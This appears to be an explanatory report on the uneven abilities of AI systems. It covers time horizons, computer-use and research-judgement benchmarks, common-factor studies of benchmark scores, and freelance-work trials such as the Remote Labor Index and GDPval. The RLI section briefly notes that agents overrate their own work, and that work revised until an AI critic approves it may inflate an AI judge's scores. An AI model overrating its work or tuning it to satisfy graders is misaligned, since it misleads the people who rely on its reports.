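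Some abilities don't have a meaningful time horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long, and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about an hour-long video may depend on only two or three moments in it, so the video's length is a poor measure of how hard the question is. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason. The price of a freelance programming job was no better as a guide to difficulty.

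### Turning a gap into a delay

If two horizons double at the same steady rate, the shorter one reaches any given length a fixed time after the longer one. That delay is the number of doublings between them multiplied by the time each doubling takes. A 50-fold gap is log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, so at four months each, the weak area is about 23 months behind. METR also put computer use about two years behind.

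The table gives the delay in months for other gaps and doubling times. The last column uses the rate METR found for Tesla.

| Gap | 2 months per doubling | 4 months | 6 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 | 13 | 20 | 66 |
| 50-fold | 11 | 23 | 34 | 113 |
| 100-fold | 13 | 27 | 40 | 133 |

Errors in the estimated size of the gap have little effect on the delay. If the true gap is 2.3 times the estimate, closing it takes only 1.2 more doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. The doubling time matters far more, because an error in it changes the whole delay proportionally. It is also the part of METR's results that held up best when ErnestScribbler recalculated them, at least for software.

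The delay is how long the weak area needs to reach the strong area's present level. By then the strong area will have improved too, and if both grow at the same rate, it will still be 50 times ahead. To catch up, the weak area has to grow faster. If it doubled every three months while the strong area doubled every four, it would reach the strong area's present level in about 17 months but need more than five and a half years to catch up.

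If the weak area grows more slowly, the gap widens. If its horizon doubled every 20 months, it would need more than nine years to reach the strong area's current level. If the strong area kept doubling every four months, its lead would grow from 50-fold to 800-fold in the first 20 months.

Growth in the weak area could also stop at some ceiling, in which case it would never catch up. The calculation can't rule this out, because it assumes steady growth. It only estimates how long the weakness will last if it is a lag, so using the result as evidence that the weakness will go away is circular.

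Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use has a similar range of almost equally difficult tasks, a horizon of a minute or two would be just below it and could soon rise quickly. But they found this range in software tasks, and nobody knows whether other kinds of work have one. They also see no particular reason for the pattern to continue in tasks longer than METR's current ones.

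In 2025, METR said it didn't know whether areas with short horizons would see "catch-up growth or stagnation", because OSWorld was its only real example of such an area.

### Computer use after 2025

OSWorld tests whether a model can do tasks such as editing a document or changing a setting in everyday computer programs, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. When it came out in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks, while people completed 72%.

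The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them. The model often had a sensible plan but missed the button. Clicking was a bottleneck, a weak component that limits performance on a whole task. A weakness like this can disappear quickly once developers fix the component. But clicking can't have been the only problem, because models had similarly short horizons on WebArena, a web-browsing test in which they could read a page's underlying structure instead of finding everything in an image.

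In 2026 the best models passed the human score on OSWorld. METR's curve gives a rough growth rate for this improvement. If all the tasks were equally long and β, the curve's slope, was 0.6, a score of 12% would mean a time horizon of about a tenth of the task length, and a score of 72% would mean about three times the task length. That 30-fold increase is about five doublings over roughly two years, or one every five months, close to what METR had found in other areas. At least on these tasks, computer use kept improving. The comparison with people is only approximate, because developers now mostly report scores on a repaired version of the test, while the human figure comes from the original.

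An AI can beat the human score on OSWorld without a long time horizon, because most of the tasks take a person only minutes, and even three times that is short. METR's estimate of a two-year delay implied that computer use would reach a horizon of an hour or two, the early-2025 level for software tasks, in about early 2027. OSWorld's tasks are too short to show whether that is happening.

OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks, and models' scores on it are low again. This is consistent with their progress on the original OSWorld, because METR's curve predicts lower success on longer tasks. A model that succeeds on 75% of short tasks should succeed on only about 18% of tasks that are 20 times as long, even if the longer tasks pose no new kind of difficulty. Long tasks may also need abilities that short ones don't, such as noticing an early mistake an hour later. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 over the next year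 or two will be better evidence than the low starting scores. If they rise about as fast as scores on the original did, the weakness is probably another lag.

### Judging research ideas

Some abilities may improve more slowly because developers can't train them in the same way. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This works best when a program can check the answer. It therefore suits computer use, where a program can check whether a model saved a file in the right folder, better than judging whether a research idea is worth a year's work, which no program can check. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers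 are harder to check.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement. A Claude model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and reported their confidence. The team kept only comparisons backed by strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred. The team estimates that another human researcher would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

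Even Fable 5's small lead over guessing may be luck. With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed every answer would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. But the gap between Fable 5 and the human score of 77% is too large to be luck. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model could also disagree with the researchers and be right.

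METR's November tests give similar but less clear evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so poor judgement in one test doesn't mean progress has stalled on all such tasks.

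Nobody can yet calculate a delay for research judgement the way METR did for computer use. TASTE has no task lengths, so its scores can't be converted into a horizon, and one round of results isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. The weakness could be a limit, or it could be a lag that starts to shrink when someone finds a better way to train for it. The two-year estimate for computer use doesn't help determine which, because it depended on computer use already improving about as fast as software.

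## Whether strength in one ability predicts strength in others

An ability with no known growth rate, such as research judgement, might still be predictable from other abilities. A model's high score in mathematics is evidence about its ability in law or software only to the extent that these abilities rise and fall together from one model to the next. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply his methods to the test scores of AI models.

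### Finding a shared dimension in many scores

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Because tests use different scales, the analyst adjusts every column to have an average of zero and the same spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If the models that do well on one test do well on all the others, this sum will be roughly each model's average score and will capture nearly all the differences in the table. Its share of the variance is the proportion of those differences it captures.

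When every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 12 unrelated tests, the share is one twelfth, or about 8%. It rises to 54% if the tests correlate at 0.5, and to 100% if they correlate perfectly.

Factor analysis, a similar method, treats each score as a mixture of shared abilities and something specific to that test, and estimates only the shared part. Some studies report the percentage of all the variance that a factor explains, while others report the percentage of the shared variance, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

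### What studies of AI models found

People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. AI models' scores usually correlate more strongly. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73, with one dominant factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. They had expected the scores to group into four abilities known from human psychology. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar dominant component in models that had learned only to predict text.

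Three studies from 2026 agree: Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The main exception is the earliest study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). It found three factors of more equal size, for comprehension, reasoning and basic language modelling, but it covered only 29 models and its statistical fit was poor.

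| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together, 33% for the largest |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% for the first component |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance for the first factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for a single factor |
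| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% for the first component |

The choice of tests affects these figures. Ilić and Gignac had no test of spatial ability, which they say may have inflated their general factor. Zhu left out the only test that used images because too few models had scores on it. So these two studies provide little evidence about vision, where models are often weak.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, including tests of video, visual puzzles and computer use. The first component captured only about half the variance in scores. The second separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Relative to their overall level, the Claude models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it fits what people generally take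 to be Anthropic's priorities.

### How much of the common factor is size or date

Larger models with more training do better at nearly everything, so a collection that runs from tiny models to huge ones will show strong correlations between abilities even if those abilities have nothing else in common. Kearns found that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. The remaining correlation is still about as strong as the one between mental tests in people.

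Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The preferred analysis added model size and also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor then broke up into three sizeable ones, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But the curve alone, with no information about size, split the factor in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%.

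Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but the release dates are public. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.7 with release date and nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the share of the shared variance explained by the first factor fell from 74.5% to about 60%.

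Whether this undermines the common factor depends on what someone wants to predict. The correlation can help predict whether next year's larger model will be better at law as well as mathematics, even if size fully explains it. It is much less reliable for choosing between two models of similar size from the same month, because most of what drives the correlation is the same for both.

The factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked four benchmarks over time. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. This drop would make sense if the new training improved reasoning much more than recall. But four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even with random scores the first component would explain at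 least a third of the variance. Krakauer says there is too little data to confirm the change.

### Predicting a score that nobody has measured

A correlation across many models doesn't show how accurately one model's scores can be predicted, so researchers test this by hiding some of a model's scores and predicting them from the rest. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled a table of published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three quarters of the entries missing. They described each model with two numbers and predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points out of 100. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.8 points when they used five known scores from each model and otherwise only data from before its release.

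Prediction also works for more practical tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a median prediction error of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 16 models on 54 agent benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, using a relationship they had worked out only from weaker models. Zhu found that tests imitating paid work did not form a separate factor, and that they correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

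These predictions are impressive, but each one relies on other models' scores on the same benchmark to estimate how that benchmark relates to the others. For a task that no model has been tested on, there are no such scores to use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that predictions are less reliable when there are few similar models to compare with. So the method works better for an ordinary new model on a familiar test than for a new kind of system or a new kind of work.

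Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but success in one area would be good evidence about an untested area only in the deep one. Epoch AI treats the Claude models' distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. To tell them apart, it suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not prepared for, though outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

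### A common factor does not make a profile even

Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 at counting objects in pictures, and 80, 85 and 90 in algebra. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one component explains all the variance. Yet every model is much worse at counting than at algebra, while most people would be better at counting. Factor analysis doesn't detect this because it begins by subtracting each test's average, which also removes any weakness that all the models share. Models' abilities can therefore have a strong common factor and still be extremely jagged, meaning uneven relative to people's.

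The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind keeps the comparison with people. With x for the model's score, and μ and σ for the human average and standard deviation, the model's z-score on task i is

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

To keep one extreme result from dominating, the team limits z to a range such as −3 to 3. The index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores around their own average z̄:

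J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

A smooth profile, with the same z-score on every task, has an index of zero. With only two tasks, J is simply half the distance between the two z-scores. The team's example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
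| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven. The team offers this as an illustration of the method. It can't establish a trend, because with two tests the result depends almost entirely on which two someone picks. If a third test had put both models two standard deviations below people, the unevenness index would have been slightly higher for the newer model (1.76) than for the older one (1.70), because the newer model improved on the first two tests but not on the third.

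The mathematics test was also close to its ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 13.2 out of 15, so no successor could get a z-score above 2.5 on it, while puzzle scores had plenty of room to rise. The index was likely to fall for that reason alone. A convincing trend would need many tests, chosen in advance, with room for scores to rise and the same human comparison group throughout.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a longer list of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult. Its ten broad abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities, and each counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Its weakest area was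 long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, where both models scored zero.

The average can hide how much such a gap matters. A system with zero for memory and full marks for everything else would score 90%, but it might be useless in a job where it has to remember what it learned last week. The same gap might make no difference in a job such as answering unconnected questions.

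### Why some abilities fall behind

One proposed cause of uneven abilities is that training depends on answers a program can check. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on expert interviews and lists hard-to-verify tasks first among its eight limitations. Toner's examples are business strategy, whose results may take years to appear, and arranging a child's summer camps, which is not intellectually hard but has no obvious score. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers may itself make models' abilities more uneven.

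If this is the main cause, a weakness should shrink once someone finds a good way to check the work, and tasks that depend on taste or long-term judgement should lag the longest. AISI suggests watching for wins in competitions that need human judges, such as essay prizes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models have been unreliable at counting mugs in a picture and doing long calculations, and a program can easily check both.

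Developers' choice of data and training goals may explain more of those cases. If so, companies fix weaknesses roughly in the order they decide to fund the work, and obscure ones can last for years even if they aren't hard to fix. Improving one ability may also harm another. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at plain text prediction (−0.50). The study covered 29 models that differed in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that the training caused either difference.

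A lack of long-term memory would produce a different pattern. Toner describes a colleague who manages grants at a university. She has to know which guidance is out of date, how several awkward computer systems work and whom to ask for an exception. Few of the steps are difficult, but nobody could easily write down all of this knowledge for a model. Some experts AISI interviewed think AI cannot automate most mental work without "continual learning", where a model keeps improving from experience after its release.

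If memory is the obstacle, models should do well on such work when someone supplies all the relevant background and badly when they have to learn it over weeks. Solving the memory problem would help in many occupations at once, whereas under the data explanation each occupation would need its own training. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, but remembering one game is very different from learning a job.

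Toner mentions two further causes that have less to do with training. The first is that some systems face people trying to make them fail. A service open to hackers does, but a scientist using AI for research has no such opponent. Better models may not close this gap, because attackers can improve too. The second is physical work. Robots can already mix and test compounds in some materials laboratories, but Toner's husband, a chemist, spends much of his time building parts, finding out why they don't quite work and rebuilding them. If this physical work is the obstacle, better scores on written chemistry questions won't remove it.

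### Formal models of uneven ability

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask whether making models larger would even out their abilities. The economist Joshua Gans, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares what a model knows to the supports of a bridge. Between supports the model has to guess from the nearest things it knows, so longer gaps mean larger errors. Suppose a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on the short one and 80% on the long one, so the average they experience is

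0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Gans concludes that users encounter a model's weak spots more often than an average score suggests. This follows only if the test weights all gaps equally, regardless of length. A test made from a random sample of users' real questions would not have this problem.

Scaling up is like doubling the number of supports, so that the spans become 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Average errors should therefore fall as models grow, while the relative unevenness of their abilities stays the same. This prediction assumes that new knowledge is added without regard to where the gaps are. Developers could make a model's abilities more even by finding and filling the widest gaps.

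In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) calculate how much of the small change a model undergoes in each training step goes towards each ability. Abilities that do little to improve the training score get a small share and develop slowly. Shu and Wei predict that the shares early in training will forecast later unevenness better than a model's size does, and that enlarging a model without widening its training goals will leave much of the unevenness in place.

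Kearns's results suggest that size can change a model's relative strengths as well as its overall ability. Simple counting and parsing improved first as models got larger, while the ability to keep track of several steps appeared mostly in the largest ones. Scale alone might therefore fix weaknesses such as losing track of steps. However, Kearns compared existing models from many developers, and these differed in training as well as size.

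Shu and Wei's theory also allows for abilities that share parts, so that training one improves another. It isn't known how much they share, and Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds differ on this same point. Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they propose adding a training goal for a neglected skill, such as planning, and comparing the result with a model trained without it. With the same budget, the other abilities would improve if planning shares a lot with them and get worse if it only takes training away from them.

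## Trials on paid professional work, including visual design

Since 2025, several groups have tested AI systems directly on whole pieces of paid work, asking people whether the results are good enough, instead of predicting job performance from scores on other tests. Of these trials, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) includes the most visual design. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025.

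### Freelance jobs with the professional's work attached

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. Many are in 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video or audio. Each comes with the brief, the freelancer's starting files and the delivered work. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

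The AI system gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work without help. Three people compare the result with the professional's work and decide, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's work does the job at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority says yes. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

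The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The team also rechecked every AI deliverable that the graders had passed, which is a better safeguard.

The paper gives no score for a second freelancer working from the same briefs. Freelancers also chose which of their old jobs to offer, and presumably didn't offer their worst. An equally skilled professional would probably lose some of these comparisons, so human level on this test is likely below 100%.

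### From 6 projects to 99

The best score has risen about sixteenfold in 13 months. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Result published | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give 16.1% for July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders had scored only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% matches 35 passes out of 218. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 out of 240, so the model seems to have passed three of the remaining 22.

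The November score of 41.3% is for a model that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced as better at coding, reasoning and vision. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) takes the score from Anthropic's published comparisons, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way, so the rise since July is too large to be chance. The early rankings are less reliable, because Manus beat the runners-up by only one project. Hinchcliffe calculates that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months but warns against assuming this will continue. The score can double only once more, to 83%, because it can't exceed 100%.

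### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

The Center for AI Safety published three of the July projects in detail. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a marquise, a long stone pointed at both ends, and realistic renders of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring is much better than those made by earlier AI models and looks fine at a glance, but up close the prongs that hold the stone are crude, rounded shapes that a jeweller would not hand over.

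Another client supplied a voiceover and asked for an animated advertisement, about a minute long, for a tree-care company. The newer models animated their figures more smoothly and timed the animation better to the voiceover. The center doesn't list the remaining flaws in Fable 5's version, but says that a client would not have accepted any of the model's three pieces as finished work.

The last project started from a scanned land-registry plan, photographs and measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and renders of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 drew the most accurate plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three AI systems, though again not to a professional standard. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the picture was unrelated to its 3D model, which was a misshapen block without textures.

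GPT-5.5's bathroom shows why a convincing picture is poor evidence of design ability. A render should show what the 3D model contains, so that the client can use it to move a wall or order tiles. By 2025, image generators were good enough for Alexander to win his bet about the fox and the raven, but a picture of a bathroom contains no measurements.

### What people took the 2.5% to prove

United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented the first results as a "reality check". It suggested that readers mention the study, in which the best systems failed 97% of the time, the next time someone predicted that AI would replace all remote workers within five years. In February 2026 the blog post *AI Still Can’t Do Most Real Jobs* called the results "sobering" and concluded that AI was far from automating most knowledge work.

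Both were fair descriptions of the systems of the day, but the figure is weak evidence against a five-year forecast. Work that nearly passes and work that is hopeless both count as failures, so a score near zero shows that systems fail now without showing how close they are to passing.

Mazeika and colleagues used a second measure for this reason. Graders compared two AI deliverables for the same project and chose the one closer to acceptable, and the team converted these choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. With the professionals fixed at 1,000, Manus rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. By the Elo formula, graders would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time, a clear difference even though Manus passed only six projects and Gemini two. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, and the team called the progress steady. The university's post mentions this progress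 and says the gap is closing, but its headline and advice are based on the 2.5% figure.

The post also claims that the researchers left out some kinds of work because they are even harder to automate, so that 2.5% "is for the easy stuff". The paper's reasons were mostly practical. It left out tutoring because that needs a live client. It also left out back-end programming, even though programming is one of the things AI does best, because graders couldn't easily judge it on a web page.

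The reasons for failure gave some hint of what might come next. Graders found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or cut-off parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. An empty file is very weak evidence about whether a system can design a house, and better tools or a second look might prevent that kind of failure. Childish drawings made of circles and squares look more like the result of a missing ability.

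### Better models or better working conditions

Between October and July, the testers changed the working conditions as well as the models. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original setup allowed $30 of computing per project, and systems worked either by typing commands or by operating a screen. GPT-5 passed four projects by typing commands and two by operating a screen, so access to ordinary software did not yet help it much.

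In July each model could do both, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, drawing, video and sound. Each model had up to 24 hours, and a powerful graphics processor if the job needed one. The budget rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. The center also added a second AI agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out.

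The center says the critic improved results but gives no separate figure for it or for any of the other changes. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better elicitation. Someone could separate the two by running an old model, such as GPT-5, in the new setup. The three models tested in July come closest to a controlled comparison, since they had similar tools. They scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8%, so the choice of model evidently mattered a lot, although Fable 5 also had three times the budget.

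The first scores probably understated what AI could do in 2025 under good conditions. But a client has to pay for those conditions. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average of $633. A sensible client would send it only the jobs it was likely to do well, and would need a way to identify them.

### An automated judge that was too generous

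Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the AI's work and the professional's and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. It tuned the judge on four earlier models until the pass rate came to about 3%, as it had with human graders. Then it tried the judge on two new models:

| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
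| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for telling which of two systems is better. But anyone who relied on it to measure how capable AI was would have thought AI could do nearly three times as much as it could.

The center's explanation is that judging design work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the false bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry, and current agents are bad at operating such programs. The new models had also revised their work until an AI critic accepted it, which may have made the problem worse, because work that satisfies one AI critic will often satisfy an AI judge. The center did not test this. The automatic grader for GenEval, the image test, made the opposite error, marking good new pictures as failures, so no standard correction applies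 when a grader is older than the work it grades.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizon depends on AI doing worse at tasks that take people longer. When the center grouped the RLI projects by how long the freelancers had needed, success stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The center decided not to calculate time horizons for RLI.

The center's examples help explain the result. A professional can transcribe a piece of music or try out a video game fairly quickly, but current models can't do either. Digital art and programming may take a person many hours and a model a few minutes. When a collection mixes such different work, a model's success depends more on the kind of task than on how long it takes a person.

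This doesn't contradict METR's results for software, where the center agrees that longer tasks are harder. Length might also matter within each trade without showing up in the total, for instance if the longer projects were in trades that suit AI. The evidence is limited, because Fable 5 passed only 38 projects, and dividing them by length into four or five groups would leave fewer than ten successes in each on average. Still, the finding is a good reason not to use a 27-hour horizon measured mostly on software to judge which design jobs AI can do.

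### Why GDPval gives a different picture

A month before RLI, OpenAI published a test of paid work that gave a far more favourable impression. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including law, nursing, editing and financial analysis, in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

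| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 28.9 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical product | 3D models, video, drawings, audio | documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Graders know which work is human | yes | no, though style can give it away |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best later score | 41.3% | about 74% |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in GDPval's first round of results. By December a newer model had reached 70.9%, according to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), and the highest score in the updated results is about 74%. Both percentages are the share of cases in which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

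The kind of work seems to explain more of the gap than its length does. RLI projects take people four times as long as GDPval tasks, but success on RLI didn't fall with length. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, and these are close to what language models learned from. Models also score highly on other tests of office work, even when the tasks take hours. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* list Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on a set of jobs from investment banking, corporate law and consulting.

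GDPval tasks also state everything the worker needs to know, whereas in real jobs, finding out what to do is often much of the effort. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut some of the background from the tasks, the model did worse. RLI briefs are complete as well, so complete instructions don't explain the difference between the two tests. Both tests probably overstate how well AI would do in a normal working week.

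The grading may also account for some of the gap. RLI's graders knew which work was the professional's and judged the other work against it, whereas blind graders don't know which work to treat as the standard. Grading the RLI projects blind could measure this effect, though it would hardly change the result for the house that keeps changing shape.

Claude Opus 4.1 had a GDPval win rate of 48% on slide presentations but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. The gap is odd for a technology that learned mostly from text. Attractive formatting may have swayed the graders, but the gap is hard to interpret because tasks in different formats also come from different occupations.

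GDPval measured the effect of elicitation, which RLI did not. GPT-5 had been putting black squares into more than half of its PDF files. The team wrote general instructions telling it to turn its work into images and check the layout, gave it web access and had it choose the best of four attempts. The squares disappeared, and the share of slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Graders preferred its work to the professional's more often, by five percentage points. That is a useful gain from a few paragraphs of instructions and some extra computing, but it is small compared with the 23 points by which the best score rose in the following months.

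Employers could also test AI on their own work, as Epoch AI has done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. These tasks require the AI to gather its own background information, as an employee would. A colleague who tried to automate his job in February had failed on every task. Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its staff. A model can score 65% and still fall short of that standard, because an employer can't use an incomplete report.

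### Consultants working with AI in 2023

In these trials the AI works alone, whereas most professionals use it as an assistant. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their colleagues studied that use in 2023, in the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a set of realistic tasks and let only some of them use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

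One group of 18 tasks involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher than those without it. In another task, consultants had to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment. The spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but details in the interview notes changed it. About 84% of the consultants without AI got this right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

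The result of the brand task shows that experienced professionals couldn't tell, from the task or from the answer, that they had moved from work GPT-4 did well to work it did badly. It doesn't show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The size of the effect is specific to GPT-4 and is now of historical interest. Anyone deciding which parts of a job to hand over to AI still faces the same problem, and it gets harder to notice as wrong answers get rarer.

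### How one weak part holds down the whole

A professional job usually has several parts that all have to be right, so one weak part, a bottleneck, can spoil the whole. Suppose a project has ten components, the AI does nine of them acceptably 95% of the time and manages the tenth only 20% of the time. If the components succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole project is acceptable is

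0.95⁹ × 0.20 ≈ 0.13

Now suppose that developers raise the tenth component to 95% as well:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The average component has improved only from 87.5% to 95%, but the project's success rate has gone from 13% to 60%. If the developers had instead made the other nine components perfect, the project would succeed only 20% of the time.

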